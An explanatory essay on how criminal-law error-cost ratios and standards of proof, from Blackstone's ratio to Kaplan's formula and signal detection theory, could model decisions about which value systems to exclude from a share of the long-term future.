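# Error-cost ratios and standards of proof as models for deciding which value systems to exclude from the long-term future

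## What is a value-exclusion threshold, and why look to criminal law for one?

A value-exclusion threshold is how confident we must be that a value system's holders would do something abhorrent with a share of the long-term future before it is right to deny them any share. A value system here means a set of views about what is good or required, together with the people or other agents who would use resources to act on it. The long-term future covers the coming thousands or billions of years, perhaps including the settlement of other stars and galaxies, and its resources are whatever matter and energy its inhabitants can reach. No institution applies such a threshold today. The idea comes from philosophers who ask how people with deep moral disagreements could divide the future's resources, and whether everybody should get a part.

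### Sharing the future through moral trade

One proposal for dividing the long-term future starts from moral trade, which the philosopher Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines as any trade that becomes possible because the parties' moral views differ. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1 percent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each gives up something fairly small, and each thinks the world is better for the deal. People with directly opposed goals can also trade. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Because the two gifts would roughly cancel, both prefer to send the money to Oxfam.

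*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, applies the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people want a future that is good by ordinary moral standards, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. One galaxy is ample for the majority, and the minority loses little by giving it up, so both get nearly everything they want. Some groups could even share the same territory. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. The essay calls such views "resource-compatible".

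The argument for sharing power rests on pessimism about moral agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would arrive at the correct moral view even under good conditions, with plenty of time and very capable AI advisers. They put more hope in a minority who do arrive at it and can then bargain with the rest. This is a reason to preserve many views, because the correct one is less likely to be represented when only a few people hold power. Excluding a value system carries a smaller risk of the same kind, since the excluded system might be the correct one.

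But as Ord points out, a moral trade is sure to improve things only in the view of the people who make it, and third parties may think the result worse. Victoria also has to trust that Paul is keeping to the diet and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts unbreakable. That would ensure Paul keeps to the diet, but it wouldn't obviously show whether he would have given up meat without the trade.

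Threats are more serious. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless someone who cares about them hands over resources. Forethought argues in its essay that, on views that weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones, most of the value of the future could be lost even if only a small fraction of resources went to carrying out threats. How well sharing works therefore depends a good deal on who takes part.

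### The case for shutting some systems out

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* addresses that problem. It identifies three traits of ideological fanaticism: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. It then discusses who should take part in a "long reflection", an imagined period of careful deliberation before humanity takes irreversible steps.

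Equal representation for all living humans is the natural starting point, and the essay presents the case for it fairly. Equal representation is democratic and inclusive, and it stands out as the option people could agree on with little bargaining. A wide range of viewpoints also improves the odds of discovering moral truth, if it exists, or otherwise of settling on principles that survive criticism from many sides. If only a few participants reach the best view, they can still trade with the others.

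The essay gives three reasons to doubt that this reasoning extends to fanatics. First, people who are already certain, and who want to lock in their beliefs and eliminate dissent, make discovery less likely. Second, they make poor trading partners. Nazi ideology requires the elimination of all Jews, so no hybrid arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, and many fanatics regard compromise itself as betrayal. Third, fanatics may use their share to forbid nearly everything other people value, or to pursue things that almost everyone else finds horrifying, such as endless punishment for their enemies, an idea that had some support in a survey. The essay warns that even 1 percent of the accessible universe could be enough for suffering on an astronomical scale. In a discussion of the essay, co-author Althaus adds that as scarcity recedes, disagreements may be less about practical questions,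 such as how to create jobs, and more about what people ultimately want.

If fanatics neither help the search for truth nor trade well, there is one less reason to include them. But only the harm they would do with a share, or with the bargaining power that comes with it, is a reason to exclude them. None of this answers the appeal to fairness, which applies to fanatics as much as to anyone else.

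The authors note that participation need not be all or nothing, because rules could admit many voices and still limit which outcomes are permissible. They oppose disempowering fanatics at any cost, since such absolutism would itself risk conflict. They also describe fanaticism as a matter of degree and warn against confusing it with strong conviction. Martin Luther King Jr., for example, held views that were radical at the time, but he stayed open to evidence and opposed violence.

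A boundary like that leaves plenty of room for mistakes. In the comments under *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a doctoral student in sociology objected that confident worldviews that see themselves as rational and universal can be just as dangerous. The student pointed to the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement. One of the authors replied that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, which violated liberal principles. Two informed people thus attributed the same atrocity to different value systems.

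### The four outcomes

Suppose, for simplicity, that every value system is either acceptable or abhorrent, and that we either include or exclude it. There are then four possible outcomes.

| | The system is acceptable | The system is abhorrent |
|---|---|---|
| **Include** | Correct inclusion: it uses its share and can trade with others | Wrongful inclusion: it gets resources for abhorrent ends (compare acquitting a guilty person) |
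| **Exclude** | Wrongful exclusion: it loses its share for no good reason (compare convicting an innocent person) | Correct exclusion: its share goes to some other use |

The cost of each error is how much worse its outcome is than that of the correct decision in the same case. For a wrongful exclusion, we compare a future in which an acceptable system has its share of resources with one in which somebody else uses that share. If the replacement would do something nearly as good, little is lost, at least for anyone who cares only about results. For a wrongful inclusion, we compare what the abhorrent system does with what would have happened if it had received nothing.

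The cost ratio is the number of times worse one wrongful exclusion is than one wrongful inclusion. At a ratio of ten, excluding one acceptable system is as bad as including ten abhorrent ones, so anyone who accepts that ratio should want to be very sure before excluding a system. At a ratio of one tenth, a modest suspicion would be enough. The table doesn't show which of these ratios is closer to the truth.

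### Blackstone's ratio

Criminal courts have faced the same four possible outcomes for centuries, and the jurist William Blackstone gave a famous answer to how the two kinds of error should be weighed. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, published in the 1760s, he wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer".

Blackstone's line, which people usually quote alone, supports a narrower rule in context. It is the fourth of five remarks on presumptions, and the full sentence advises courts to be cautious with "presumptive" evidence of felony, meaning evidence from which a court has to infer guilt. Two of Matthew Hale's rules illustrate this. A court should never convict someone of stealing an unknown person's goods merely because the accused can't explain having them, and never convict anyone of murder or manslaughter before someone has at least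 found the body. Hale knew of two cases in which people were executed for murdering someone who was missing but alive. The penalty also matters because, as *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) stresses, death was the only punishment for many crimes in Blackstone's time and earlier, and nobody could undo the mistake.

The number has varied over time. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh 1997) traces it in England from John Fortescue, who in 1471 preferred to let twenty evildoers escape death, through Hale's five in the seventeenth century to Blackstone's ten. Benjamin Franklin later said a hundred. In the twelfth century, the Jewish legal theorist Maimonides had already said a thousand, arguing that executing people on less than absolute certainty would lead by degrees to convicting them at the judge's whim.

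Such lists often credit Voltaire with the figure two, as in the epigraphs that Laudan (2006) collects in *Fixing the Standard of Proof*. That figure seems to have arisen by accident in translation, since in the French Voltaire writes of risking the rescue of one guilty man. The figures range from one to a thousand, which suggests that most of these writers were expressing an attitude, not reporting a measurement.

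The sentence is also ambiguous. It can be about how many errors occur (an error ratio), so that a good system of courts acquits about ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. Or it can be about how bad the errors are (a cost ratio), so that one false conviction outweighs ten false acquittals. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, reads it the second way. According to *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, the leading modern defence of Blackstone's principle is that false convictions are simply worse than false acquittals. The article attacks this defence for ignoring effects on the justice system as a whole. Hardly anyone defends the first reading as a literal target. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* observes that nobody wants courts to ensure that exactly ten guilty defendants go free for each innocent one convicted.

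The ratio of the errors' costs can easily differ from the ratio of how often they occur. If prosecutors bring only watertight cases, jurors might agree with Blackstone about the costs and still acquit almost no guilty defendants, because the evidence almost never leaves them in doubt. The number of errors depends on which cases reach court and how good the evidence is, as well as on what jurors think of the errors. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) argues that jurors who convict only when at least 91 percent certain may produce a ratio quite different from the ten false acquittals per false conviction that lawyers commonly expect.

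The cost reading is the useful one for deciding whom to exclude, but "better" sets only a minimum for how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. Someone who thinks it is 150 times as bad can agree with Hale, Blackstone and Franklin, and must disagree only with Maimonides. The reading also assumes that harms add up, so that ten false acquittals are ten times as bad as one. That may be roughly right for burglars, but it is much less clear for value systems, since a single one making threats might spoil the bargain for everybody.

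Blackstone's critics noticed some of these problems early. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that writers competed for applause by raising the number of guilty men they would free to spare one innocent, from several to ten, a hundred and a thousand, until some demanded absolute certainty, which in effect meant punishing nobody. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected to any fixed number because "Everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing". His objection applies with more force to value systems, since an abhorrent one that is wrongly admitted might receive a galaxy, and could do far more harm there than a wrongly acquitted thief who steals again.

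### Standard, burden and presumption

Courts give jurors a standard of proof rather than a cost ratio. Ross defines a standard of proof as a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough for a positive finding, such as a verdict of guilty. Most civil cases use the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and which requires only that the claim be more likely true than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which requires a high probability but not the near-certainty needed for a criminal conviction. Courts use it in some civil matters where more than money is at stake, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital. The choice of standard can decide the outcome. For example, a criminal court sometimes acquits a defendant of sexual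 assault and a civil court then finds the same person liable for it.

Ross notes that decision theory turns an error-cost ratio of ten into a threshold of about 90 percent, which is roughly where judges in some surveys put proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) reports a range of 90 to 99 percent. Courts avoid giving a figure, which Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find odd because the same courts endorse exact numbers when they discuss Blackstone's ratio. Jurors and lawyers differ widely over what "reasonable doubt" means, so one defendant may go to prison and another go free on much the same facts.

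The burden of proof is a separate rule, which settles who loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries it, and has to prove both the forbidden act and the state of mind that makes it a crime. The accused need not prove anything. Behind that lies a presumption, a conclusion that stands until someone brings enough evidence against it; in this case, that the accused is innocent. (Blackstone's "presumptive evidence" uses the word differently, for an inference towards guilt.)

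The burden of proof matters more when the standard is higher. If the standard is "more likely than not", the burden decides the outcome only in the rare case where the evidence balances exactly. If the standard is 90 percent, it decides the outcome whenever neither side can reach 90 percent. At that standard, a rule that admits every value system unless someone proves it abhorrent would let in many doubtful ones, while a rule that admits a value system only if someone proves it acceptable would exclude most of them.

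It is far from obvious that these legal tools suit decisions about value systems. A court tries a person for a past act, under a law that existed before the trial, and the punishment has a maximum. Anyone deciding a value system's share of the future would be judging what its holders might do later, often by moral standards those holders reject, and the stakes could include whole galaxies. How sure should anyone be that a value system is abhorrent before excluding it? And how much worse would excluding an acceptable value system have to be than including an abhorrent one to justify requiring that much certainty?

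## How does a ratio of costs become a threshold of proof?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, explains how a cost ratio becomes a threshold. Its usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, carrying an umbrella is a small but certain nuisance, while leaving it at home risks a soaking. The umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above the point where the two options have equal expected utility, and a threshold of proof is the same kind of point.

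### Kaplan's formula

In the late 1960s two legal scholars, John Kaplan and Alan Cullison, independently applied this reasoning to criminal trials. Kaplan's version needs only two quantities. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, given all the evidence, and let K be the cost ratio, so that a false conviction costs K and a false acquittal costs 1. A jury that convicts makes a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, so the expected cost of convicting is (1 − p) × K. A jury that acquits makes a mistake only if the defendant is guilty, so the expected cost of acquitting is p × 1. Convicting is the better choice when

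p > (1 − p) × K

which rearranges to p > K / (1 + K). The threshold is therefore

**threshold = K / (1 + K)**

With Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. At that probability of guilt, convicting has a one-in-eleven chance of causing a harm of 10, and acquitting has a ten-in-eleven chance of causing a harm of 1, so the expected harms are equal. Equivalently, the rule is to convict when the odds of guilt are better than K to 1, where K is the ratio of the two harms.

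The historical figures from Hale to Maimonides, read as cost ratios, give these thresholds:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Largest acceptable chance of innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (Blackstone reversed) | 9% | 10 in 11 |
| 1 (equal costs) | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 5 (Hale) | 83% | 1 in 6 |
| 10 (Blackstone) | 91% | 1 in 11 |
| 20 (Fortescue) | 95% | 1 in 21 |
| 100 (Franklin) | 99% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 (Maimonides) | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 |

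Blackstone's ratio is twice Hale's and raises the threshold by about eight points, but Maimonides' ratio is ten times Franklin's and raises it by less than one point. Hardly anyone can tell a 99 percent probability from a 99.9 percent one, so when ratios are this high, people who disagree enormously about costs may still reach the same verdict in almost every case.

The formula can also convert a standard of proof into a ratio of costs. Requiring 95 percent certainty to convict implies that a false conviction is 19 times as bad as a false acquittal. This can be a check on what people say they believe. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* describes a survey in which people compared the two errors. Some of their answers implied a surprisingly low standard for reasonable doubt, and some respondents changed their answers once they learned this.

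### Bringing in the correct verdicts

A trial can also end in a correct verdict, and Kaplan's formula has no place for how good that is. In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe proposed a version with all four outcomes. In the usual shorthand a conviction is a "positive" and an acquittal a "negative", and each is true or false depending on whether the verdict is correct. Writing U for utility:

- expected utility of convicting = p × U(true positive) + (1 − p) × U(false positive)
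- expected utility of acquitting = p × U(false negative) + (1 − p) × U(true negative)

At the threshold the two are equal. Putting the terms for a guilty defendant on one side and those for an innocent defendant on the other gives

p × [U(true positive) − U(false negative)] = (1 − p) × [U(true negative) − U(false positive)]

and solving for p gives the form that the philosopher Larry Laudan and his co-author Harry Saunders use:

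**threshold = [U(true negative) − U(false positive)] / {[U(true positive) − U(false negative)] + [U(true negative) − U(false positive)]}**

The first square bracket, which appears again at the end, is what the court loses by convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting them. The other is what the court loses by acquitting a guilty person instead of convicting them.

Erik Lillquist, another legal scholar, assigns illustrative values to the four possible outcomes. A true acquittal gets 0, because he sees it as neither a gain nor a loss. A true conviction, the best outcome, gets 1, and a false acquittal, its mirror image, gets −1. A false conviction gets −10, because it is ten times worse than a false acquittal. The gap between a correct and an incorrect verdict is 0 − (−10) = 10 for an innocent defendant and 1 − (−1) = 2 for a guilty one, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 2), or 83 percent.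 Lillquist accepts Blackstone's ten but still arrives at Hale's threshold, because acquitting a guilty person also forgoes the benefit of a correct conviction, which doubles the loss from 1 to 2.

Other values change the threshold much more. In *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, Laudan and Saunders (2009) reject the common belief that every plausible set of utilities leads to a very high standard. They list several proposals that all make a false conviction ten times worse than a false acquittal but assign different, reasonable values to correct verdicts. The resulting thresholds run from 55 to 95 percent, so Blackstone's ratio alone doesn't settle whether to convict at 60 percent. For example, with Lillquist's other figures unchanged, valuing a true conviction at 7 lowers the threshold to 56 percent, while valuing a true conviction at 0 and a true acquittal at 9 raises it to 95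 percent. Laudan and Saunders argue that some plausible values would take the threshold below 50 percent.

### Why only differences count

The trouble with "ten times worse" goes deeper than a missing pair of numbers. Utility has no natural zero. Lillquist set a true acquittal at 0, but that was a choice, and nothing about the verdicts would change if he had set it at −10. Subtract 10 from all of his values:

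| | Original | Minus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True acquittal | 0 | −10 |
| True conviction | 1 | −9 |
| False acquittal | −1 | −11 |
| False conviction | −10 | −20 |

A false conviction, at −20, now looks less than twice as bad as a false acquittal, at −11, so Kaplan's formula would give a threshold of 65 percent instead of 91. The four-outcome formula still gives 83 percent, because the gaps between right and wrong verdicts are still 10 and 2.

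Temperature works the same way. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. But a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 on either scale. The Kelvin scale avoids the problem by starting at absolute zero. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* rates the chance of finding a similar zero for utility as "incredibly slim". This is why Laudan and Saunders call Blackstone's ratio unintelligible as a statement about utilities.

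The ratio makes sense again if we measure the gap between each error and the correct decision in the same case, as we did when defining the cost ratio for value systems. K is the ratio of these two gaps, and K / (1 + K) gives the same threshold as the four-outcome formula. For Lillquist's figures, K is 10/2, or five. Kaplan's shortcut of comparing the errors alone is safe when the two correct outcomes are about equally good, because we can then set the value of both to zero. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* defends that shortcut for detaining people who may commit crimes later.

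With value systems the shortcut is risky, because what an acceptable system does with its share could be worth much more, or much less, than the replacement use to which an excluded system's share goes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share is worth 100 in the hands of an acceptable system and −50 in the hands of an abhorrent one, and that the replacement use is worth 90. Wrongful exclusion then costs 10 and wrongful inclusion costs 140, so the threshold is 10/150, or about 7 percent. If the replacement use is worth only 10, the costs are 90 and 60, and the threshold jumps to 60 percent. Neither value system has changed at all. When the replacement is the same in both cases, and we leave aside threats and trade, the formula shrinks to

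threshold = (acceptable use − replacement use) / (acceptable use − abhorrent use)

The threshold depends on where the replacement falls between the best and worst outcomes the share might produce, so any estimate of the cost ratio needs to include the replacement.

Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number also leaves the threshold unchanged. This undermines the argument, common in courts, that the criminal standard should be strict because the accused has so much to lose. The law professor Louis Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that high stakes make false acquittals worse too, and that scaling both harms equally doesn't change the balance between them. Likewise, the size of the long-term future is no reason for a high or low threshold unless it affects one error more than the other.

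### When there is no threshold

So far, we have assumed that each error is worse than the correct decision in the same case. If either error isn't, no threshold exists, because the same option is better whatever the facts. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* takes two cases from Kaplan in which evidence of guilt or innocence would make no difference. A jury might think it better to convict a particular defendant than to acquit, even if the defendant is innocent of the charge. Or it might think the penalty so harsh that acquittal is better even for the guilty.

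Both cases can arise with value systems. If the replacement use is better than what even an acceptable system would do, exclusion is always the better choice. That should worry us, because people who are sure of their own values, and expect to control whatever others lose, will think this about nearly everyone. They could follow the formula and exclude every rival without examining any of them. Inclusion is always the better choice if excluding even an abhorrent system would make matters worse, perhaps by starting a war that does more damage than the system would have done with its share.

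When both errors are worse than the correct decisions, there must be a threshold. Kaplow argues for this from consistency. If cases are identical except for the probability of guilt, a court that convicts at one probability has no reason to acquit at a higher one, and a court that acquits at one probability has no reason to convict at a lower one. Deciding the cases in between narrows the gap between the two ranges to a single point, which is the threshold.

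Tribe worried that there might be several such points, because the costs might depend on the probability. For example, convicting an innocent person on flimsy evidence might be worse than convicting one whom all the evidence pointed to. If the costs change in a straight line as the probability rises, the equation for the threshold becomes quadratic, which can have two solutions. But conviction is clearly the worse choice when the probability of guilt is zero and the better choice when it is one. A quadratic curve that starts below zero and ends above it crosses zero only once in between, so there is still just one threshold.

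### Laudan's complaint about reasonable doubt

If a threshold should follow from what is at stake, "beyond reasonable doubt" is an odd way to express one. Laudan calls the American criminal standard a mess, both ill defined and arbitrary, and asks why it is not set still higher or much lower. The US Supreme Court has held that due process requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Laudan thinks this is "daft", because fairness requires only that all similar cases be held to the same standard, whatever it is.

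According to *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, a reply to Laudan, his main charge is that "reasonable doubt" makes the verdict depend on how confident jurors feel, whereas a real standard would specify how strongly the evidence must support guilt.

Laudan would rather set the standard openly, by asking what each outcome is worth. He and Saunders suggest asking judges or jurors how much they would pay to turn a false acquittal into a true conviction, and how much to turn a false conviction into a true acquittal. These amounts measure the two differences in value that the four-outcome formula uses, so they would give a threshold without anyone having to choose a zero point for the scale of value.

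Laudan's own estimate of the stakes points to a lower standard. Picinali's *Can the reasonable doubt standard be justified?* (2018) reports his calculation that each false acquittal in a trial for violent crime allows more than 36 further crimes, about seven of them violent, during the time the defendant would otherwise have spent in prison. On those figures, accepting Blackstone's ratio of ten false acquittals to one false conviction means treating one false conviction as being as bad as failing to prevent about seventy violent crimes. If the right ratio were six, the threshold would fall to 86 percent. Laudan's *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2018) proposes a lower standard for serial offenders, because wrongly acquitting them does more harm than wrongly acquitting first-time offenders.

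Laudan's crime figures are the weak part of his argument. One critic called them "back-of-the-envelope math", and Picinali agrees that more cautious estimates of reoffending are plausible. Picinali's article, a dialogue between rival moral theories, ultimately defends reasonable doubt by appeal to respect for the defendant rather than a sum of costs. But someone could reject all of Laudan's numbers and still agree that a court relies on some view of the costs even if it won't discuss them.

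*Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2018) proposes keeping the phrase "reasonable doubt" but redefining it as whatever standard minimizes the expected social cost of wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals combined. Judges' remarks about letting ten guilty men go free would then count as estimates of those costs. This answers the charge of arbitrariness but not fully the charge about confidence, because a juror who feels "91 percent sure" may be reporting a mood as much as the evidence. A decision-maker still needs a way to get from the evidence to the probability.

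### Kaplow's objection: what happens outside the courtroom

Evidence changes a probability through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often we would see this evidence if the charge were true than if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, uses this to restate standards of proof. Where a decision simply allows or forbids something in future, as with a licence or a new drug, an authority should forbid it when

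likelihood ratio > (prior odds that it is harmless) × (loss from forbidding something harmless / gain from forbidding something harmful)

The last fraction is the cost ratio, so this is the K / (1 + K) rule with the evidence separated from the starting odds. Doctors reason in the same way. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient is healthy, a test is uninformative, and needless treatment does a hundredth of the harm of leaving the disease untreated. The doctor should treat, because a 20 percent chance of disease is far above the threshold of about 1 percent. If the costs were reversed, even strong evidence could fall short. If only one value system in a hundred were abhorrent and the cost ratio were ten, the evidence against a particular system would have to be more than 990 times as likely if that system were abhorrent as if it were acceptable.

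Kaplow's objection is that most trials are not like this. Courts punish past acts largely to influence what other people do. A lower standard deters some harmful acts, because offenders expect punishment more often. It also "chills" some harmless ones, because innocent people fear mistaken punishment and stay away from anything that might look suspicious. For example, doctors who fear lawsuits may avoid high-risk patients. When these effects are what matters, the best rule is to punish when

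likelihood ratio > (harmless acts chilled × loss per act) / (harmful acts deterred × gain per act)

The numbers chilled and deterred are those that would result from slightly lowering the standard. The prior odds no longer appear. The usual standards of proof depend only on how likely it is that this particular defendant is guilty, but here that probability is no longer enough to decide the case.

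A stricter standard of proof might increase the number of innocent people convicted. If it weakens deterrence, there will be more crimes and more investigations, and so more chances to catch the wrong person. Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond to the change, and Kaplow admits that the evidence needed to set real standards is not readily available.

How much of this applies to value systems depends on when people learn the rule. If the decision is made once, without warning, after everyone's values are settled, it can't deter anyone, so Kaplow's objection doesn't apply. Exclusion is then like refusing a licence for a nuclear power plant, where a small probability of disaster may be enough to justify refusal. But Kaplow assigns zero value to a forbidden activity, which is a convenient assumption when nothing replaces the activity, whereas an excluded system's share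 of the future would go to someone else.

If people know about the rule years in advance, it becomes what Kaplow calls a mixed case, in which the effects on earlier behaviour count alongside the direct ones. The need for approval, for instance, affects which drugs companies develop. Some holders of abhorrent views might moderate them to keep a share. Others might only hide them, so the rule would leave their views unchanged and make the evidence less reliable. Meanwhile, people with unusual but acceptable views might stop developing them in case a tribunal took them for fanatics. That could do a lot of harm if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope, the correct moral view first appears in a small minority.

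Kaplow also gives a reason for strictness unrelated to the accuracy of any one verdict. Governments can use courts against their opponents, and demanding strong evidence makes this harder. A very tough standard may be best for such prosecutions, though Kaplow sees a practical problem in identifying them. This is less of a problem with value systems, because nearly every case carries a similar risk of abuse. The people deciding have values of their own and may well gain from whatever share of the future they deny to someone else.

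## Does a strict threshold produce the ratio of errors it promises?

A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 91 percent won't usually acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. The ratio of errors also depends on how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent and on how many of the people on trial are guilty. Signal-detection theory shows how these factors combine with the threshold to determine the ratio.

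### Two overlapping curves

Engineers first developed signal detection theory for radar, where an operator who sees a faint blip must decide whether it is an aircraft or noise. Some noise looks stronger than some aircraft, so any rule for raising the alarm will lead to some mistakes. Psychologists later borrowed the theory to study perception. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, the theory builds on Gauss's insight that measurement errors scatter around the true value in a bell-shaped curve.

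Suppose all the evidence against a defendant in a trial could be summed up in one number. Innocent defendants score 0 on average, but some score higher because a witness was mistaken or they happened to be near the scene. Their scores form a bell curve. Guilty defendants' scores form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), is called d′, or "d-prime". If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the evidence can't distinguish the guilty from the innocent. A cut-off halfway between the peaks puts about 16 percent of each group on the wrong side if d′ is 2, and about 2 percent if d′ is 4.

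The court convicts everyone who scores above a cut-off called the criterion. Convicting a guilty person is a "hit", acquitting one is a "miss", and convicting an innocent person is a "false alarm". For value systems, a miss is a wrongful inclusion and a false alarm is a wrongful exclusion. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The best place for the criterion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the guilty curve at a given score divided by the height of the innocent curve. Kaplow shows why only this ratio matters. Evidence found in just 1 percent of harmful cases can still be strong if it is found in only 0.1 percent of harmless ones, while evidence found in 20 percent of harmful cases points towards innocence if it is found in 80 percent of harmless ones. Strong moral conviction might also point towards innocence, since plenty of admirable people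 have it.

As with licences and new drugs, the cost ratio K and the base rate b together settle how strong the evidence must be. The court should convict when the likelihood ratio is above

**critical likelihood ratio = K × (1 − b) / b**

For two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a score of

criterion = d′/2 + ln(critical likelihood ratio)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm.

### One threshold, any ratio

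Suppose the cost ratio is ten, d′ is 2 and half of all defendants are guilty. The critical likelihood ratio is then 10 and the criterion is 1 + 2.30/2, or 2.15. This is slightly above the average score of a guilty defendant, so the court acquits 56 percent of guilty defendants. It convicts 1.6 percent of innocent defendants. Because the two groups are the same size, there are about 36 false acquittals for each false conviction, rather than ten.

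If we change only the base rate, we get:

| Share of defendants who are guilty | Criterion | Guilty defendants acquitted | Innocent defendants convicted | False acquittals per false conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.45 | 99.3% | 0.0004% | 2,300 |
| 10% | 3.25 | 89% | 0.06% | 170 |
| 50% | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 36 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 17% | 15% | 11 |
| 99% | −0.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 2.8 |
| 99.9% | −1.30 | 0.05% | 90% | 0.5 |

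The court in every row convicts exactly those defendants who are more than 91 percent likely to be guilty. In the last row, only one defendant in a thousand is innocent, so it takes very strong evidence of innocence to bring the probability of guilt below 91 percent. As a result, the court convicts most of the innocent defendants in that row.

The central result of Michael DeKay's *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* is that a 91 percent threshold can lead to any ratio of errors, including more false convictions than false acquittals. The ratio depends on the base rate of guilt and on how well the evidence distinguishes the guilty from the innocent, measured by d′. If half of defendants are guilty, there are about 380 false acquittals per false conviction when d′ is 1 and about 15 when d′ is 4.

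The cost ratio of ten describes the trade-off between errors at the margin. If the court in any of these rows made its criterion very slightly stricter, it would add ten false acquittals for each false conviction it avoided. Someone who thinks a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal is indifferent to that trade, which is why they would set the criterion there. The threshold doesn't fix the ratio of total errors, but if the court's probabilities are accurate, no more than one in eleven of the people it convicts will be innocent.

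Good lawyers have confused the relative badness of the two errors with their relative frequency. In 1970 Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court wrote that the standard of proof affects how often each error occurs, and that the standard should reflect how bad each error is. Tribe and the *Harvard Law Review* took the aim to be more false acquittals than false convictions. DeKay defends Harlan, who had claimed only, and correctly, that a lower standard would lower the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions. Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, calls DeKay's argument against setting standards by error ratios "unrefuted".

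An error ratio would be a poor target even if a court could achieve it. Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan, in an example that Dan Markel quotes in Jotwell, imagine a system that wrongly convicts 9 people in every 100 trials and wrongly acquits 90. That system meets Blackstone's 10-to-1 ratio, but 99 of its 100 verdicts are wrong.

Cullerne Bown has a less extreme example. Suppose we knew the results of two policies for the same defendants. Policy X wrongly acquits 1,300 people and wrongly convicts 385, and policy Y wrongly acquits 1,572 and wrongly convicts 101. He thinks the law has no rule for choosing between them, and proposes a measure that computer scientists use to evaluate search engines. But a cost ratio is enough to choose. Moving from X to Y spares 284 innocent people and frees 272 more guilty ones, so anyone who thinks a false conviction is at least as bad as a false acquittal should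 prefer Y. The error ratios are 3.4 for X and 15.6 for Y, and knowing which is closer to ten wouldn't tell us which policy does less harm.

### Laudan's comparison of risks

Laudan also thinks Blackstone's ratio is the wrong measure, but he would replace it with another ratio. His *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) proposes judging a legal system by comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone whom a court falsely acquitted. This is attractive because it puts both errors in terms of harm to the same person.

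*The Law's Flaws* (Walen 2017), a review of Laudan's book of the same name, reports Laudan's figures of about 1 in 22,700 a year for the risk of being falsely convicted and 1 in 2,300 for the risk of being a victim of someone falsely acquitted. The second risk is about ten times the first, so on these numbers an ordinary person should worry more about false acquittals unless a false conviction is at least ten times as bad as being a victim.

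An earlier version by Allen and Laudan put the lifetime risk of being wrongly convicted of a serious crime at 0.25 percent at most and the lifetime risk of being a victim of one at 83 percent. They doubted that a wrongful conviction was 332 times as bad as being a victim. These figures are more dramatic but less relevant, because the 83 percent covers all serious crime, and a court can't prevent a robbery by someone it has never tried. Markel objects in Jotwell that "serious crime" runs from armed robbery to murder, and that many people would rather be robbed than spend years in prison for a robbery they didn't commit. He adds that the average doesn't show who bears each risk, which could differ a lot between neighbourhoods. The legal scholar Keith Findley, quoted in Quantitative Jurisprudence's *Blackstone’s Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence*, rejects the comparison itself, because harm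 that the state inflicts differs in kind from harm that private criminals do.

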